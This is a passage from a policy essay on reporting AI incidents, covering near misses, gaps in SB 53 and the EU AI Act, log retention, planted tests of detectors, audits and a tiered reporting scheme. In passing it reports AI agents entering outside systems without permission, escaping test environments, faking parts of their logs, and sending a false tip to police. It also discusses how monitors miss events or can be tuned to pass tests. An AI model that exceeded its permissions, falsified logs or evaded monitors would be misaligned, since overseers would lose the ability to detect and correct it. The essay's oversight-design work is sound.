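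Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio is similar for AI, reporting every near miss individually could overwhelm a small agency.

There is less reason for confidence in the voluntary half of the plan. Since March 2025, Forum members have had an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. A model's false tip to the police doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. The forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used. Voluntary schemes also depend on companies joining, and Wei and Heim describe a confidential US railway scheme, modelled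 on aviation's, that only 23 of 800 railroad companies had joined.

Requiring developers to report how many near misses they have recorded would avoid much of this dispute. The authority would know the total without having to read a report on each near miss, and developers could still discuss the details among themselves.

### What the reports are for

Wei and Heim argue that the design of a reporting system should depend on whether it is meant to help people learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Few systems do both well, because learning requires candid reports and the threat of a fine discourages them. One solution is to send compulsory reports to a regulator and voluntary ones to a separate body that can't punish anyone. That body may also be more willing to hear about incidents, since a regulator can worry that a long list of them will reflect badly on its own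 work.

Arnold and Llerena, whose analysis of the Hugging Face attack appeared above, would base the threshold on whether an event would change the authorities' view of the risk. This test fits the purpose of reporting better than a casualty count, and it would cover harmless events that reveal a new ability or a broken safeguard. But a developer would have to guess what the authorities already believed, and could guess in its own favour. The test seems most useful as a catch-all after a list of specific events.

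Ortega's *AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (March 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" for a frontier system before deploying it, report incidents to a government agency afterwards, and revise their safety and security procedures with the agency's involvement. The agency could compare incidents with the written case. For example, if a developer had claimed that its agents could not leave a test environment, one escape would matter even if it did no damage. However, the proposal covers only incidents after deployment, so it would miss many of the 2026 cases.

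The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, discusses how to implement California's SB 53. It describes how to sort incoming incident information as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years, and says California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California's governor published more specific recommendations the same month. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel wanted to expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations have no legal force without new legislation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A shorter deadline alone would not have required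 a report of the Hugging Face attack, since state officials thought it fell below the threshold.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried out a set of reporting criteria on known cases. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI laws and other fields, reduced them to eight, and arranged them as a flowchart:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this area, such as military use?
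3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, with or without harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
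7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The possible outcomes were "escalate" (countries need to coordinate a response), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) and "discard" (no international response is needed). A discarded incident could therefore still be worth reporting to a national authority.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
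|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users made sexual images of people without consent on Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
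| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian-funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
| Russian-linked websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |

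The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI. They worked less well for the Grok images and the psychological harm, because no single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate, though users made about 6,700 of the Grok images an hour at the peak. Both cases escalated only because criterion 4 let the assessors combine many small harms.

Even then, the result depended on judgement. Neither case reached level 4 in any category when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these scores. The escalations therefore show what a sensible assessor might do with the flowchart more than what its written thresholds require.

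The discarded ricin case illustrates a risk in the first criterion. A rule that requires proof of AI's role at the start will exclude open cases, where the cause is still unknown, just when an authority could help to investigate. Discarding the ricin case may have been right, since AI involvement was unconfirmed and the accused already knew some toxicology. Still, keeping open cases under a "cause unknown" label would take little effort.

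The exercise is useful for finding gaps, but it can't measure how often the criteria fail. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents, and other assessors might have made different decisions. All ten were publicly known, so the sample has the same survivorship bias as the databases and provides no evidence about silent failures. It also includes no trivial events, so it can't show how many false alarms the criteria produce.

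### What the laws would miss

Gomez and colleagues use the cases to describe four weaknesses in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, although they did not check every incident against each law.

The laws usually require a report only after harm occurs, even when the developer can see the danger but not its results. For instance, a developer may know that somebody has copied its model's weights without knowing what the thief does with them. The laws also apply their thresholds to each incident separately, so many small harms with one cause may never meet them. Some thresholds are hard to apply, such as "serious harm" to health, which a developer can't measure from its logs. SB 53's numerical limits are clear, but they leave out a wide range of less severe harm.

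The fourth weakness is that the laws are written for incidents with a beginning and an end. A harm that continues at a low level across a large population, which Gomez and colleagues call a standing condition, has neither. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a person would have become ill without the chatbot, and there is no particular day on which the reporting clock should start. If the existence of harm triggered reporting, the company would always have to report, and the reports would soon become meaningless.

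For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances like those banks use for fraud losses. Developers would agree on what to measure, monitor it continuously and report when the rate rose abnormally. Suppose a developer checks a random 100,000 users every week and expects 70 to show signs of a crisis. Chance will typically move the count by about eight, so the developer could set the alarm at 96. If the true rate rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, the count would reach 96 in about two weeks out of three.

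A tolerance can also make the existing harm look acceptable. In this example, the alarm would probably not go off if 0.07% of users had been in distress from the beginning. A company that doubled its users could also double the number of people affected without changing the rate. The authority should therefore limit the total number of people affected as well as the change in the rate. It would also need data from several companies to judge whether the original rate was normal, but developers currently define these harms differently.

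### Observable triggers or harm

Some events should be reported before anyone knows whether they caused damage. The WHO's International Health Regulations require countries to report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same approach to AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single person can see both the dangerous event and its consequences.

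For AI agents, the trigger could be that a model entered a system its developer had no permission to use, or that a monitor failed while agents had internet access. Employees can check these facts in the logs. By contrast, under SB 53's deception category, they must judge whether an event materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

If the law requires a report when an agent exceeds its permissions, a developer can reduce its reports by giving every agent broader permissions. The trigger should therefore depend on something the developer doesn't control, such as whether the owner of an outside system agreed to the agent's access.

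Companies do use such gaps to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that excused companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data. Under these laws, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

Observable triggers will also bring in reports of harmless events, which the authority will need to sort. Sorting takes less work if staff can classify an event from a short form, and if the rule allows one report for many events with the same cause.

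### A deadline and a search of old logs

SB 53's reporting period starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define that word, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers. A better rule would start the period when any employee or contractor has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if the legal department hasn't yet classified the event.

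The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that developers can meet only if they already know the root cause. Under such deadlines, developers would either send unreliable reports or rush the investigation. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports, which solve most of this problem. The developer would send the basic facts quickly and add the cause later, so a 48-hour deadline would be demanding but not unreasonable.

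The form should ask for separate dates of occurrence and detection, because nobody can calculate the detection lag without both. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the European Commission's template asks for both dates and an end date, but does not formally define them. The end date could be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped.

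A reporting deadline that runs from discovery still favours developers that don't look for incidents, so it should come with a duty to check past records. When any developer finds a new kind of failure, the authority could ask the others to search their own logs for it. Anthropic did this voluntarily after the attack on Hugging Face and found three break-ins in about a day.

Searching old logs creates legal risk for a company, so a duty to search also gives it a reason to delete logs early. The law would therefore need to set a minimum storage period. A year would have been enough for Anthropic's January break-in, though longer lags are possible. The search period should match the storage period so that developers know how far back they must look.

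### A minimum duty to monitor and keep logs

A basic monitoring standard could require developers to record every agent's network connections and tool use, store these records where the agent can't alter them, and review them on a fixed schedule. Sidhu and colleagues would also have developers record changes to permissions, safeguards and approvals. Such records could show whether a human decision contributed to an incident, which a transcript alone might not.

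The most serious drawback of storing logs for longer is the risk to privacy. Logs of customers' conversations contain medical, financial and other personal details, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Training and evaluation logs usually involve fewer outsiders, and they recorded many of the 2026 incidents, so the longest storage periods could apply to them first.

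Automated monitoring won't be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. The study covered many kinds of operational incidents, so the figure may not apply to rogue agents. Still, it is a good reason to give victims a way to report. People often complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product had told the shop or service provider, and 10% had told a government agency. Developers should therefore have to log outside complaints as possible incidents, and app makers that use their models should have to forward the complaints they receive.

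### Reporting the number of runs

An incident count is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity it covers. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 agent runs and review a random sample of them. Developer A finds three incidents in 10,000 runs, and developer B finds six in 60,000. B has recorded twice as many incidents, but if the reviewers catch every incident in the runs they examine, the estimated totals are 30 for A and 10 for B. Both developers should report how many runs had outside access, how many they reviewed and how they chose which ones to review.

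Companies may object that these figures would reveal to competitors how much they train and test. The authority could keep exact numbers confidential and publish ranges. Making the figures comparable is harder, because one run may last a minute and another a whole day. Hours of agent activity with outside access might be a better unit. An hour of searching for recipes is still not equivalent to an hour of hacking, so developers would have to report separate totals for a few broad kinds of task.

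### Planted tests of detectors

The share of runs a developer reviews doesn't measure how reliably it recognises incidents in those runs. An auditor could estimate this by planting artificial incidents in the logs and counting how many the developer finds.

The result depends on the quality of the artificial incidents. A developer might tune its monitor to the test, and an AI reviewer might dismiss a planted transcript because it looks artificial. Copies of real incidents are more convincing, but they are biased toward failures that somebody detected. The auditor should therefore vary the copies, for example by removing the model's written reasoning, since one of Anthropic's monitors detected far more when it was given only the actions. The auditor should also keep some test types secret and replace them regularly.

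Reviewers would still need to read some random logs without a checklist, to find failures the auditor had not thought of.

### Independent audit

Planted tests are weak evidence if the developer designs, runs and marks them itself. In the White House accord of September 2026, six technology companies agreed to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator who would assess whether their monitoring and detection are effective, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify what the auditor must test.

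Auditors may be reluctant to criticise the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, which investigated both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters. California's panel recommended licensing auditors and suggested that the state consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would reduce the pressure, but the state would have few qualified organisations to choose from.

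An auditor also needs to choose what to examine, or the audit could repeat the omission in Anthropic's first search. The auditor should start with network records and a full list of systems that had internet access, then check the logs against both.

### Safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal promise that authorities will not use a timely report to punish the reporter, or will limit such use. GovAI recommends piloting one to encourage early, candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports protection from liability arising from participation. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith.

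Developers have some reason to worry that their incident reports will be used against them in lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents the same week the state published its reporting recommendations. A company that expects its report to appear in a lawsuit will probably have its lawyers write it, and engineers may learn little from it.

But broad protection would be unfair to victims. If an AI agent damages a company's server, the company should not lose its claim for compensation because the developer reported the incident on time. The safe harbour could instead reduce government penalties for promptly reported events, while leaving private claims in place and excluding developers who conceal events or alter logs. That would weaken the incentive to report, because private claims may worry a developer more than fines. Near misses are easier because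 they cause little or no harm to compensate, and Wei and Heim report that researchers generally agree that punishing people who report them makes no sense.

### What can AI borrow from other industries?

There are few established AI schemes to copy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

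The AI industry can copy aviation's use of confidential reports to a body that doesn't regulate the reporter, and of automatic records that don't depend on anyone's honesty. Wei and Heim doubt that voluntary reporting will transfer easily. AI developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and the industry has almost no unions like those that help run some of aviation's reporting programmes. Harm from a general-purpose model can also occur in almost any industry, so there is no single group of professionals to recruit as reporters.

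A good test for AI safeguards, taken from nuclear power, is whether a fault could have prevented a safety function from working. Developers can apply this test to a monitor or a network barrier. They can't yet calculate how much the fault raised the probability of catastrophe, because AI has no agreed accident model comparable to the NRC's plant models. Severity scores for AI near misses will therefore remain rough judgements for some time, and a threshold that relies on a precise probability of catastrophe would be premature.

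Cybersecurity rules provide the reasonable-belief trigger and the practice of combining incidents that share a cause. But they usually require the victim to report, and the victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, so both victims and developers need a way to report.

AI developers have an advantage over all three industries because they can keep an agent's actions, the results and often the model's written reasoning, then search them months later for failures nobody had thought of at the time. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in this way. An aviation authority can't do the same with every cockpit conversation. The logs are imperfect, and some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of theirs. But searching logs repeatedly is cheap, so it is reasonable to require fewer immediate reports and much better storage.

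### An illustration with three tiers

The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers. It combines a few immediate reports with totals for common events and random checks of everything else.

- Tier 1 is an individual notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that the event happened.
- Tier 2 is a quarterly total, with the number of runs and the share reviewed.
- Tier 3 is a searchable log that an outside auditor samples.

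The developer must tell anyone its model has affected, whichever tier applies.

Suppose that in one year a developer's detectors find four unauthorised entries into outside systems and eight wrongly submitted web forms. Its network filter also blocks 400 attempts to enter outside systems and records all of them. The authority at first believes that the detectors catch 80% of such entries and forms, but an audit shows that they catch only 20%.

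| Event | Tier at 80% detection | Tier at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entry into an outside system | 1 | 1, with a new search for similar entries |
| Blocked attempt | 2 | 1, with one report for each cause |
| Wrongly submitted web form | 3 | 2 |
| Unexplained six-hour monitor outage | 2 | 2, but the poor detection rate itself goes to tier 1 |
| Seven-month-old entry found in a log search | 1 | 1, with a second search by a different method |

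**Unauthorised entry** belongs in tier 1 whether the detection rate is 80% or 20%, because the outside organisation may need to act at once. The rate found by the audit affects how many undetected entries the authority should expect. If four entries are found, an 80% rate implies one more undetected (five in total), while a 20% rate implies 16 more (20 in total).

**Blocked attempt.** Under the *c*/*B* rule, with the earlier figures of $200,000 for a report and $10 million for early notice, individual reports are worthwhile when more than 2% of blocked attempts reveal a serious hazard. Assume, as before, that one near miss could have revealed the weakness behind each serious event. At 80% detection, that gives five such near misses for 400 blocked attempts, or 1.25%, so totals are enough. At 20% detection, it gives 20, or 5%, so individual reports are worthwhile. The tier changes when detection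 falls below 50%. Repeated reports of one flaw would add little, so the authority should accept one report for each cause.

Eight recorded web forms imply a true total of 10 if 80% are detected, or 40 if only 20% are. If the authority asks for totals for any type of event that probably happens more than 25 times a year, forms move from tier 3 to tier 2. A form that could mislead the police or an emergency service should go straight to tier 1, because the recipient may act on it. The Philadelphia tip would therefore have required an individual notice, though most mistaken forms would not.

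A six-hour monitor outage matters less if an audit shows that the monitor was already missing 80% of events. The outage can stay in tier 2 if the developer still has the logs and searches them afterwards. If the logs are gone, or agents kept their internet access with no other safeguard, the outage belongs in tier 1. The audit result is also serious, because it means a main safeguard has been failing for an unknown period. The developer should report it immediately, even though no particular event caused it.

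An old event belongs in the same tier as a recent one. The 72 hours start when the search gives the developer a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a developer that finds an old event and reports it promptly is not late. If the search method catches only 20% of such events, finding one suggests that it missed about four others. The same search would probably miss most of them again, so the developer should try a different method.

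These changes depend on small numbers. If the auditor planted 50 artificial incidents and the detectors caught 10, the 95% range for the detection rate is roughly 11% to 33%. Developers would need to report each blocked attempt individually if the true rate were anywhere in that range. But the count of four recorded entries could also be unusually high or low by chance, so an authority would do better to combine several developers' data before changing a general rule. It could require the extra searches immediately, because they are useful even if the estimate later changes.

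Linking the tiers to audited detection rates would also give developers a reason to improve their monitors. Under most reporting rules, a company that looks harder for incidents has more to report. Under this one, a developer that raised its detection rate from 20% to 80% might find more incidents at first, but it would need to send fewer individual reports about blocked attempts. The authority should keep sampling the events it moves down a tier, in case the developer has only become better at passing the test.
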